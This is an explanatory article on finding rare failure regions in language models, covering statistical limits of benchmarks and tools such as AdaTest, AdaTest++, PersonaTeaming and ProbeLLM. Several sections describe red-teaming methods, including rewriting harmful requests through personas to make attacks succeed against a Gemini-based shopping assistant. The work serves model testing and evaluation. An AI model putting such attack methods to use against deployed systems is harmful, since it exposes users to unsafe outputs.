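# Adaptive search for failure regions in language models

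## How can a model with low average error still fail badly on some queries?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called a query, and writes a reply. Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs it on a list of test queries and reports an average, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly or the percentage of harmful requests it refused. These averages are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to a model's worst replies, because a model can handle nearly all queries well and still fail repeatedly on a small group that the list barely covers. Testers can look for such groups using adaptive search, a family of methods in which they choose each new query based on how the model handled earlier ones.

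The *target model* is the model under test. The *query distribution* gives the frequency of each possible query, either in a test set or in real use, and these frequencies can differ greatly between the two. The *judge* is the person, program or second model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Formally, it is a function that takes a query and an output and returns yes or no. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a simpler function that takes only the output, and study the probability that a query drawn from a given distribution leads to an output with some unwanted property. Judging correctness requires the query as well, since "42" is right for some questions and wrong for others. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same query can fail on one attempt and pass on the next. The chance that it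 fails is its *elicitation probability*. For most of what follows, we can treat each query as simply failing or passing.

Arithmetic gives the cleanest examples because a calculator can check the answers. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) checked every problem of a given type up to a given size and recorded the size at which errors began. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of December 2025, multiplied correctly when both numbers were at most 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It was also wrong about whether the string 11000 contains an even number of ones, and it accepted a string of eleven brackets as balanced, though no string of odd length can be. The open model Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, with about 137 of 9,801 wrong and errors beginning once a factor reached 43. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B had the same average accuracy, but its errors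 began at 34, a difference the average doesn't show.

### Regions and slices

When a model gives a wrong answer, a tester usually wants to know whether it also fails on similar queries. A *failure region* is a set of related queries on which the target model fails much more often than elsewhere. A *slice* is a set of queries that someone selects by a stated property, such as "questions containing a negation".

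Slices are the older idea, from work on ordinary classifiers. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) noted that a model's overall performance can fail to reflect its performance on small slices, and called for slices that are easy to understand and whose poor results are not due to chance. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) described the same problem in medical imaging models, where performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labeled. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines a slice as a function that returns 1 for examples inside it and 0 for the rest. A slice is an error slice if its average loss exceeds that of the whole population by more than a set margin. Slice discovery algorithms look for such functions when nobody has named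 the property that defines the slice in advance.

A failure region is the set of queries on which the model fails, and it may differ from the slice of queries that fit a tester's description of those failures. Suppose a model fails on questions that combine a negation with a date. A tester who collects twenty failures might notice the negations and report that the model cannot handle negation, even though it may do well on the full slice of questions containing a negation. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) raises this objection to automatic slice discovery, citing earlier work in which models that did badly on a discovered slice often did not do badly on the complete slice for the same concept.

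Failures do cluster in practice. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful clinical harm. Without reference material, the models chose such an answer 12.0% of the time on average, but on each of the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models did. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for at least a third of the high-risk answers. If every question had carried the same 12% risk, independently for each model, only about three in ten models would have chosen a high-risk answer on the worst question, so chance is not a plausible explanation. These results don't show whether the 15 questions share any property besides being hard, which they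 would need to count as a slice.

Training to minimize average loss contributes to these failures. A group that makes up a small share of the training data can add only a little to the average loss, however badly the model performs on it. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a case with linear classifiers in which accuracy on the rare group falls toward zero as its share of the data shrinks, while a method that minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group keeps accuracy on the rare group close to 100%. That method needs to know which group each example belongs to. The theorem does not extend to large language models, which are not linear classifiers, and some groups are harder than others regardless of their size. Still, an average objective gives more weight to common cases in any model.

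### From average error to rare error

How large can the badly handled set be, given the average? Let each query carry a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's answer is, and let the *excess loss* be the amount by which this exceeds the loss of the best possible answer to that query. Excess loss is never negative. Write e for its average over the query distribution and pick a threshold t. The queries with excess loss above t contribute at least t times their share to the average, and all the others contribute at least zero. Hence t × share ≤ e, or

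share of queries with excess loss above t ≤ e / t.

A model with low average error can still fail completely on a small fraction of queries, and Markov's inequality limits how large that fraction can be. If the average excess loss is 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a complete failure, the model can fail completely on at most one query in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the load on deployed models at billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, that rate would mean a million complete failures daily. The same average could also come from a loss of 0.1 on one query in a hundred. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because a model that is perfect on 999 queries in a thousand and entirely wrong on the last one meets it exactly.

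*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) applies the same step to randomness in training. If a learning algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a model with an error rate of at most ε, its average error is at most ε + δ, even if every other training run produces a model that is always wrong. By Markov's inequality with t = 1/2, at most a fraction 2(ε + δ) of inputs are answered wrongly with probability at least 1/2 over training runs. With ε and δ both at 1%, that is at most 4% of inputs, but the proof does not identify which ones.

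In general, the inequality limits the size of the bad set but doesn't show where it is. Much more elaborate results can have the same limitation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that only estimates the probability of statements. They define its failure set as the queries on which the system is nearly certain but an ideal reasoner with the same data would not be. At their caution level of 0.1, for example, a query belongs to the set if the system assigns more than 95% to a statement that deserves less than 90%. They argue that the share of such queries under a given query distribution goes to zero as training continues. That would be useful, but a tester still wouldn't know which queries remain in the set at any given point, and Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their argument.

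The exclusion matters because how rare a query is depends on the query distribution. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs that are very rare in training can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when someone shifts it on purpose, as with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A query that makes up one in a million of ordinary queries can make up all the queries from a user who has found that it works.

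Some queries in ordinary traffic are rare but serious. According to OpenAI figures from October 2025, reported in heise online's *ChatGPT*, about 0.01% of messages to its chatbot show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. Before an update, GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of such conversations; OpenAI expected 92% afterwards. Each week, 0.07% of users show these signs, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated to be about 560,000 people out of roughly 800 million weekly users. Even if every reply to these messages changed from wrong to right, the overall error rate would fall by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

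### What random testing can see

Testing more queries puts a tighter upper bound on how often a model fails. Suppose the model fails on a share p of queries, and a tester draws n queries independently from the query distribution. Each query passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p. If 3,000 tests all pass, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%, because a higher failure rate would produce no failures in 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

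Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance of a clean run for a range of failure rates and test sizes. The table below shows some of those values. The 520-test column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the 2,100-test column matches the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit.

| True share of failing queries | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
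|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on one query in ten thousand will pass all 520 tests about 95% of the time. Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless, and the top row supports this view. Passing all 520 tests multiplies the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by nearly 14. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

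*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when testing finds no harmful outputs, the standard exact confidence interval for the failure rate has a lower limit of zero. After 520 tests without a failure, the interval runs from zero to 0.57%. Wu and Hilton point out that when the probability of failure is far below 1/n, where n is the number of tests, the observed rate is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

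The difficulty is worst for the most severe errors, which tend to be the rarest. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the errors of open models by severity and converts the results of a 10,000-query evaluation into counts per million queries. Two Mistral models have nearly the same overall error rate, 57.9% and 56.6%. At a severity of 3.5 or more, they have 2,503 and 750 errors per million, respectively. At 4.0 or more, the counts are 250 and zero. The gap at 3.5 is large enough to take seriously. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because 10,000 tests with no such errors are still compatible with a rate of up to 300 per million.

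A fixed benchmark has all of these limits and some others. Jones and colleagues say that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. The prompts are often variations on a few templates, so a model tends to pass or fail them together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics: with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective number of tests is about 29% of the nominal number, so 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones. The prompts also come from a different distribution from real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks. Without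 some assumption linking the two distributions, a perfect benchmark score places no limit on failures in real use, since all the failures might be in a region that the benchmark hardly samples and users visit constantly. Running the same prompts again on the same model also adds little information.

Sato could check every case for multiplication, but nobody can do that for free text. Suppose a slice makes up 0.01% of queries and the target model fails on half the queries in it. Random testing would find one such failure in every 20,000 queries on average, while a tester who already knew the slice and wrote queries inside it would need about two. Nearly all of the random queries fall outside the slice, and adaptive search tries to reduce that number by using each result as a hint about where to look next.

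### Finding, describing and estimating

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only for independent draws from the query distribution, and an adaptive tester deliberately draws from a different one. Kaur insists that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A failure found this way is still real, but the proportion of probes that failed is a poor guide to how often users will encounter a failure. It therefore helps to separate three tasks: finding one failing query, describing the region around it, and estimating how often users' queries will fall in that region.

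Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation made a similar distinction earlier. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. The second task is poorly suited to language because almost any exact wording is rare, so the single most likely failing query is of little use. A description that covers many wordings is more useful.

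Finding a failure is the easiest of the three to verify, because anyone can run the query again. But the number of failures found can overstate how many distinct ones there are, since many successful attacks may be rewordings of the same one. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods built to find a failure tend to converge on a single one, perhaps the likeliest or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

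Describing the failures means stating a property that picks out the failing queries and few others. More sampling does not achieve this by itself. The Stanford thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* argues that sampling methods produce examples of failure without a high-level description, and it presents a technique that searches for a logical formula to cover them. In Sato's case, the failure found is 127 × 82. "Products with a three-digit factor" is a possible description, but it may be a poor one, since the model may get most of those right.

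A region's contribution to the overall failure rate is the share of queries that fall inside it multiplied by the failure rate inside it, and a tester may know only one of these. OpenAI has published both a share of messages and a rate of desired replies for psychosis and mania, but the two appear to come from different sets of conversations, so they can't be combined into a failure rate for live use. Multiplying a failure probability that does apply to live use by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation, assuming independent queries under fixed conditions. Its results show that the forecast also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of outputs but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS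 produced gibberish in 6.10%, so counting gibberish as a failure raises the forecast for GPT-OSS and barely changes Gemma's.

Before release there is no real traffic, so the tester has to take the query distribution from somewhere else. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test can partly substitute for real traffic, though it cannot account for changes in use over time.

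## How do a person and a language model search for failures together?

For years, testers wrote most of their queries by hand. CheckList, a testing framework from 2020, lets a tester write sentence templates with blanks, then fills them in to produce many tests of one ability, such as handling negation. Dynabench, a crowdsourcing platform from 2021, lets people type inputs into a live model and try to make it fail. With either tool, the tester still has to think of the kind of sentence the tested model gets wrong. A language model can write candidate sentences much faster than a person, but many of them are useless as tests because the model lacks information about what behavior the tester wants.

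*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which a language model, called the *tester model*, writes test inputs for the target model and a person decides which ones to keep. In the experiments, the tester model was GPT-3, and the targets included commercial sentiment classifiers, a toxicity filter and GPT-2. These are all far weaker than today's models, so the results are dated, but tools from 2025 and 2026 still divide the work in much the same way.

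### One round of AdaTest

A test in AdaTest is an input together with an expectation about the output. The expectation may be that the model gives a particular label, avoids a particular label, or gives the same answer to two inputs that differ only by a full stop. For a model that writes text, it may be a property of the output, such as that a separate classifier does not rate the model's continuation of "Immigrants are" as toxic. Because a program can check expectations like these, it can score hundreds of tests before anyone reads them. Each test gets a *failure score*, which is high when the model fails. The score can be pass or fail, but a continuous score is more useful. If a sentiment classifier should not label a sentence negative, the score can be the probability it assigns to "negative".

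The tester keeps the tests in a tree of topics, like folders on a computer. To get new tests for a topic, the software writes some of its existing tests, seven by default, into a prompt as a bare list without instructions, and the tester model adds one more item. The software favors tests with high failure scores, but it also adds random noise to the scores, skips tests at random a quarter of the time, and lowers the score of any test that resembles one it has already picked. Without these adjustments, a single strong failure could rank highest in every prompt and make the proposals too alike. The software puts the highest-ranked tests last in the list because the end of a prompt has the most influence on what a language model writes next.

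AdaTest collects 25 to 150 proposals this way, runs them through the target model and sorts them by failure score. The tester usually reads only the top few, accepts the good ones and may move some into new subtopics. The accepted tests then become candidates for the next prompt.

The tester has to check each proposal because it inherits its topic's expectation, which may not fit. In the paper's main example, the topic "Sensitive" contains neutral statements about identity, which a sentiment classifier should not call negative. The first tests, from CheckList, had revealed no such failures. One round of proposals showed that Microsoft's commercial classifier rated "I am a racial minority" as negative, which is a real failure. Another high-scoring proposal was "I am tired of being silenced". The classifier correctly called that negative too, so the tester left the proposal out. A fully automatic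 version with the same expectation would have counted it as a failure and written more sentences like it.

### From a passing test to a failing one

One participant in the paper's experiments was looking for negative restaurant comments that the classifier would label positive. The first test, "This is not good", got a confidence of 0 for "positive". The participant then accepted a proposal that complained about a pizza, and the confidence rose to 0.28. A similar complaint about Thai escargot reached 0.6. The fourth accepted test, "I didn't think the eggs were very good", reached 0.94.

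The second step shows why a continuous score helps. The classifier chooses among three labels, so the winning label always has a probability of at least a third. The pizza sentence, at 0.28, therefore still passed. A judge that returned only yes or no would have treated it like the first sentence, and the tester would have had no sign that indirect complaints of the form "I didn't think" were worth pursuing. Systems that write free text often provide no such score. A tester could use the elicitation probability instead, but estimating it takes many samples of the same query.

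The failures also depended on small differences in wording. The same classifier correctly labeled "I really liked this place" as positive but labeled "I really like this place" as neutral, and few people would think to try both.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compare the loop to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution π that is hard to sample directly. In the standard version, the algorithm is at some point x, and a proposal rule q suggests a new point x′. The algorithm moves there with probability

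min(1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x))),

and otherwise stays at x and counts x again. Under mild conditions, this rule ensures that in the long run the algorithm visits each point in proportion to its probability under π. In the comparison, the tester model plays the part of q and the person does the accepting and rejecting.

The two methods otherwise differ, and Ribeiro and Lundberg say only that they are similar in spirit. A person accepts a test because it is valid, on topic and close to failing, and no formula sets the probability of acceptance. The next proposal depends on several saved tests instead of one current point. The software moves low-scoring tests down the list, where the person will probably never see them, and nothing corrects for the tester model writing some sentences more often than others. The saved tests are therefore not a sample from any known distribution. If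 one topic holds forty failures and another twenty, it doesn't follow that the first kind is twice as common, even among the sentences that the tester model tends to write. "Hill climbing", a term the paper also uses, is a better name because the search keeps moving toward higher scores and can get stuck at the first peak it reaches.

### Fixing a model and testing it again

AdaTest has an outer loop in which the developer repairs the target model and then searches again. In the experiments, the repair was fine-tuning, meaning further training on the failed tests mixed with the original training data. Once the model has trained on those tests, they can no longer show whether it is good, so the developer needs new ones. Another round of search produces them with little effort.

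Ribeiro and Lundberg show why the second search matters with a sentiment model that rated neutral statements about immigration as negative. Fine-tuning corrected this, but a new search found that the model often called sentences about immigration neutral whatever they expressed, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which it should have labelled negative. The model had learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the training examples for the wrong reason. Fine-tuning on both sets of tests removed this error as well. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, a general-audience summary of the work, says that other shortcuts may remain after such a repair.

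To measure this more broadly, Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired a model that detected duplicate questions and another that classified sentiment, and tested both with existing CheckList suites. They counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before repair, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39. For six badly failed topics per model, they produced repair data in two ways. One was to take 50 template examples from the topic, and the other was to run the AdaTest loops from five seed examples until new failures became hard to find. The loops took three to four rounds on average and produced about 42 tests per topic for the duplicate-question model and 56 for the sentiment model.

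In the great majority of cases, training on AdaTest data fixed the topics the data came from, and some others, without breaking any. Training on template data often broke topics that had been fine. Training on data from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break topics, so the benefit doesn't come just from more varied sentences. On a separate set of question pairs designed to mislead duplicate detectors, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% after training on AdaTest data and fell to 32.9% after training on templates. Accuracy on ordinary question pairs fell slightly either way, from 91.9% to about 91%. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that AdaTest may have introduced errors that none of these tests could detect.

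### How much faster do people find failures?

Ribeiro and Lundberg ran two controlled studies of the search. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, used for auto-complete. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes each, covering two topics per model with both AdaTest and CheckList. Every task started from four tests the model passed. The researchers built a matching interface for CheckList, with live scores, so a better screen design couldn't explain the result. They also removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting.

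The second study compared AdaTest with an improved version of Dynabench that updated its prediction at every keystroke. The 24 participants had no background in programming or data science. Half described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They looked for political opinions that they would feel comfortable posting online but that Perspective, a commercial toxicity filter, rated as toxic. Microsoft gives the average failures per minute in both studies:

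| Target and topic | AdaTest | Comparison tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier, clearly positive text | 2 | 0.3 (CheckList) |
| Sentiment classifier, negated positive text | 1 | 0.2 (CheckList) |
| GPT-2, stereotypes about Muslims | 0.6 | 0.1 (CheckList) |
| GPT-2, stereotypes about African Americans | 1.1 | 0.2 (CheckList) |
| Toxicity filter, political opinions | 1.5 | 0.15 (Dynabench-like) |

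The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

The tenfold gain for non-experts is less certain. For each political viewpoint, participants always used the Dynabench-like tool for five minutes before using AdaTest for ten, so they had already practised when they reached AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper bound of 2.5 on the effect of this practice by comparing how well people did with the Dynabench-like tool on their first and second viewpoints. The bound is probably generous, because participants had used the two tools for a total of fifteen minutes before starting the second viewpoint. Dividing ten by 2.5 still leaves a fourfold gain. However, the average person found only 0.15 failures per minute with the Dynabench-like tool,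 or less than one in five minutes, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio noticeably.

This study also tested whether people can stand in for one another. Participants wrote opinions for their own side and then role-played the other side. Six other people judged whether they might appropriately post the statements written for their own side. Statements by people writing for their own side passed this check about twice as often as those by role-players, so many of the role-players' "failures" were sentences the supposed speakers would not use. A language model can supply more wordings, but the person accepting them has to know which ones are realistic.

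Neither study shows how much of the gain came from adapting to earlier results. AdaTest also wrote sentences for its users, which the other tools did not do. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) came closer to separating these two effects. Its tool, AdaVision, retrieves pictures from a collection of five billion instead of generating sentences. Forty people used it once in full and once with the adaptive features off, so that it retrieved pictures by topic name alone. They found almost twice as many failures with the adaptive version. Twelve people found at least two distinct bugs with it, and only one person did so without it. Pictures may differ from text, but this smaller gain suggests that a good part of AdaTest's fivefold gain came from simply having a fast source of candidates.

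### Giving the person more control

A person using AdaTest steers it mainly by choosing which tests to keep. Someone who suspects that the target model mishandles sarcasm has to write or find a few sarcastic sentences and hope that the tester model imitates their sarcasm and not, say, their subject. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, saw this as a weakness and built AdaTest++, which adds four features.

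The first is a box where the tester can ask for tests in plain language. The second is a tree that stays on the screen and shows the number of passes and failures in each topic, so the tester can see which topics they have barely tested. The third is a "Not Sure" label alongside "Pass" and "Fail", with a separate folder for the unclear cases. People often change their idea of a correct answer as they see more examples, and forcing them to choose between "Pass" and "Fail" leads to inconsistent labels.

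The fourth is a menu of five prompt templates, which Rastogi and colleagues drew from interviews with six researchers who had each studied algorithmic harms for more than seven years. They saw that these experts began testing a sentiment classifier with what they already knew about language models, such as their trouble with negation. After a failure, the experts formed a hypothesis and tried to test it. One found that the classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread other sentences with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. With one template, the user can request tests that follow a sentence pattern with a blank, which suits this kind of guess. With others, the user can request tests with a given subject and style, or a list of the kinds of test that a domain contains.

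Six practitioners at a technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, starting from 13 topics that the researchers supplied. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, starting from two example failures. Those testing the classifier saved an average of 27.6 failures each, and those testing the bot saved 19.6, or about 0.8 per minute overall. The tester model had written 80% of the failures saved for the classifier and 64% of those saved for the bot. The failures covered 26 topics, including arithmetic, invented facts about fictional entities, and neutral sentences about female priests that the classifier rated as negative.

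The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AdaTest++ is faster than AdaTest. Rastogi and colleagues report earlier rates of 0.6 to 2 failures per minute for AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList, but participants in those studies had an easier task, with a narrow topic and four starting tests. In the AdaTest++ study, people who were not specialists in algorithmic bias chose their own topics and still found failures at a similar rate.

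On average, each person marked 1.6 classifier tests and 6.3 bot tests as "Not Sure". The latter were about one in eight of the bot tests they saved. One of these tests stated that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the bot should correct the premise, follow the pattern or just do the multiplication. With open-ended questions, testers may have to decide what counts as a failure during the search.

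Rastogi and colleagues also saw confirmation bias. Two people who believed that the bot could not do simple arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences that mention them, and so could not tell whether the classifier was reacting to the bias or to the mention of Mormons. To show that a certain kind of query is a failure region, a person needs to know how often the model fails on it, which they can't work out from the failures alone.

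### Who should do which part?

More recent tools differ mainly in which steps they leave to the person. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) focuses on repairing a chatbot's instructions, the standing text that tells it how to behave in a particular application, rather than the model itself. The tester model reads these instructions and proposes user messages that they may not cover well. When the chatbot gets one wrong, the person writes down why, with two suggested reasons to choose from. The system then generates three similar messages to see whether the reason predicts further failures, suggests a change to the instructions and reruns every saved test. In a study with 16 people, participants wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with this method than with a simpler tool.

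Writing down a reason is useful because it turns a single failure into a claim about a group of queries. Three more messages are only a weak check of that claim. Even if they were independent draws from the group and the model failed on all three, the true failure rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. They are not independent draws, because the system generates them to preserve whatever the person thinks caused the first failure.

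Another approach lets the person choose the perspective. With the tool from *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a tester describes a character, and a model rewrites harmful requests as that character might phrase them. The tester can then edit the results. In a study with 11 practitioners, people who made more edits had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that refining prompts is more productive than inventing new characters. But each edit is also another attempt, so we would expect some link between edits and successes, and 11 people are too few to settle the question. One participant said that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, a problem AdaTest's role-players also had four years earlier.

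The largest of these studies concerns who judges the output. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students test a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each student spent twelve minutes working alone and twelve with three AI helpers, in varying order. One helper proposed messages, a second flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. With help, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no successes either way.

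It is hard to say how much of this threefold rise came from better attacks, because the students decided whether their own attacks had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they could see the helper model's assessment as they did so. The helper flagged 275 of 310 replies as failures, and in 96% of those cases the student recorded the same type of failure. The students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They didn't defer completely, since they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. Still, they rated 43% of replies as high or critical in severity with help and 14% without it. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from, which would help separate better attacks from a change in how the students judged them.

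The suggestions also affected what the students wrote themselves. With assistance, 12.9% of their own messages succeeded, compared with 4.4% when they worked alone. Some said they had learned new tactics from the suggestions. Six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one began to imitate the style of the suggestions.

These results favor having the model propose tests and the person judge them. A bad proposal does limited harm, because the person can discard it in a few seconds. Having a model judge the tests is riskier, because people tend to go along with a finished verdict, and a mistaken one records a false failure or hides a real one. Using one model in several roles also calls for caution. In the shopping study, the target and all the helpers were versions of Gemini 2.5. One practitioner whom Park and colleagues interviewed worried that machine-written prompts "converge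 upon averages".

### What failures per minute leaves out

Failures per minute is the number of tests a person completes per minute multiplied by the share that fail. A tester can raise both by staying where they have already found failures. Suppose one person finds sixteen failures in eight minutes, all complaints about food that begin with "I didn't think", and another finds four failures of unrelated kinds in the same time. The first has four times the rate, but the second knows more about where the model fails. Removing near-duplicates helps only a little, since complaints about pizza and escargot may look different enough to pass the filter.

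For this reason, some newer work counts the two separately. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that runs without a person choosing each step. It distinguishes single failures from failure modes, which are recurring patterns of failure that share a cause. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares test-generation methods by failure rate and coverage, and reports a trade-off between them.

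The studies with people give mixed evidence about coverage. In one of Ribeiro and Lundberg's case studies, a bilingual speaker looked for gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translation. Without AdaTest, the speaker tried combinations of 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about family members and jobs. With it, the failures alone covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates. In the shopping study, the helpers raised the average number of attack strategies each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But without help, the class as a whole had already tried every strategy and reached every type of failure that the researchers listed. The helpers spread known ideas among more students, but we can't tell from a fixed list whether they led to anything outside it.

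The six participants in the AdaTest++ study created 27 topics in total, and only two overlapped. Since three people testing the same model rarely arrived at the same topics, a fourth would probably have found more. This suggests that half an hour each was nowhere near enough to cover the space, though the evidence is rough because people name topics in their own way and may have chosen different areas to explore.

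Failures per minute is an even poorer guide to how often users will run into a failure. Lee and Kahng measured how much the result depends on the kind of test requested. In simulations with fixed rules for what counted as an error, 3.1% of messages failed when the tester model wrote typical user inputs, and 63.5% failed when it wrote cases that the instructions might not cover. The higher rate is a success for the search, but it overstates the failure rate on typical inputs by a factor of about twenty. Even the lower rate is based on what a language model considers typical, which may differ from what users send.

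The same gap appears between CheckList and AdaTest. An earlier CheckList suite had found a 0% error rate on negated positive sentences for Microsoft's classifier, while people using AdaTest found about one failure per minute on the same topic. Both results can be correct, because the templates covered a few sentence patterns that the classifier handled well, while the adaptive search focused on patterns that it didn't. Neither result measures the share of real customer reviews that the classifier would misread.

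A tester can estimate that share more accurately by drawing fresh examples from a region after the search has ended. Gao and colleagues did this for 30 topics from AdaVision sessions. They retrieved new pictures using each topic's description, excluded any the tester had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted. The image classifier failed on an average of 28.5% of them, compared with 1.3% for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". This shows that the topics were regions of elevated failure rather than chance collections of failures. Judging how much they matter in use would also require knowing how often users submit such pictures.

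Repairing the failures and then testing on naturally occurring data gives indirect evidence of how common the failures were. One team at a large software company had spent three months on a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes, using CheckList and extra training examples from GPT-3. Its F1 score, which combines missed tasks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 on newly collected data. After about four hours with AdaTest, the team raised the score to 0.77, and the model improved by nearly as much on a second new dataset. A gain of that size on ordinary text would be unlikely if the search had found only sentences that rarely occur. It also means that the original failures were fairly common, so this case doesn't show that the same method would find a failure region that makes up one query in ten thousand.

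## How can the search run without a person choosing each step?

In AdaTest, a person chose the topics, threw out tests with wrong expectations and decided when to move on. A fully automatic search needs a substitute for each of these decisions. It also needs a measure of success other than the raw number of failures.

*ProbeLLM* states the problem formally. After t tests, the history contains every question tried so far and whether the target model failed it. A policy is any rule that uses this history to choose the next question, up to a fixed budget of tests. The policy should make the following sum as large as possible:

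U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m).

Here K is the number of distinct failure modes found, n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of failures found in each mode, and m is the maximum number of failures counted from any one mode. With m = 5, a search that finds forty failures in a single mode scores 5, while one that finds three failures in each of four modes scores 12.

No policy can maximize this sum directly, because the search groups failures into modes only after testing ends. ProbeLLM therefore guides its search by the share of tests that fail, which it can track during testing.

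Any such search has to divide its budget between writing more questions like those that have already caused failures (exploitation) and trying kinds of questions whose failure rate is still uncertain (exploration). Too much exploitation yields many copies of one failure, and too much exploration yields isolated failures with no pattern. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it.

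### How ProbeLLM picks the next question

ProbeLLM begins with questions from an existing benchmark and collects some that the target model fails. These become the starting points of two trees. In the Macro tree, each new question should cover a new topic. In the Micro tree, each new question is a variant of an earlier one, for example with a different name or quantity. Each node is a question the target has already answered, stored with the reference answer and the result.

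When the search tests a new question, it adds the result to every node on the path above it. Each node v therefore has a count N(v) of the tests made through it, and dividing the failures among them by N(v) gives an observed failure rate p(v). To choose where to go next, the search starts at the top, picks one of the two trees, and then moves down level by level. From a node u, it always moves to the child v with the highest value of

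p(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v)).

This is an upper-confidence rule. The first term favors children that have produced many failures. The second term, weighted by β, is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as a child receives more tests. The search stops at a node with room for another child, and the tester model writes a new question there.

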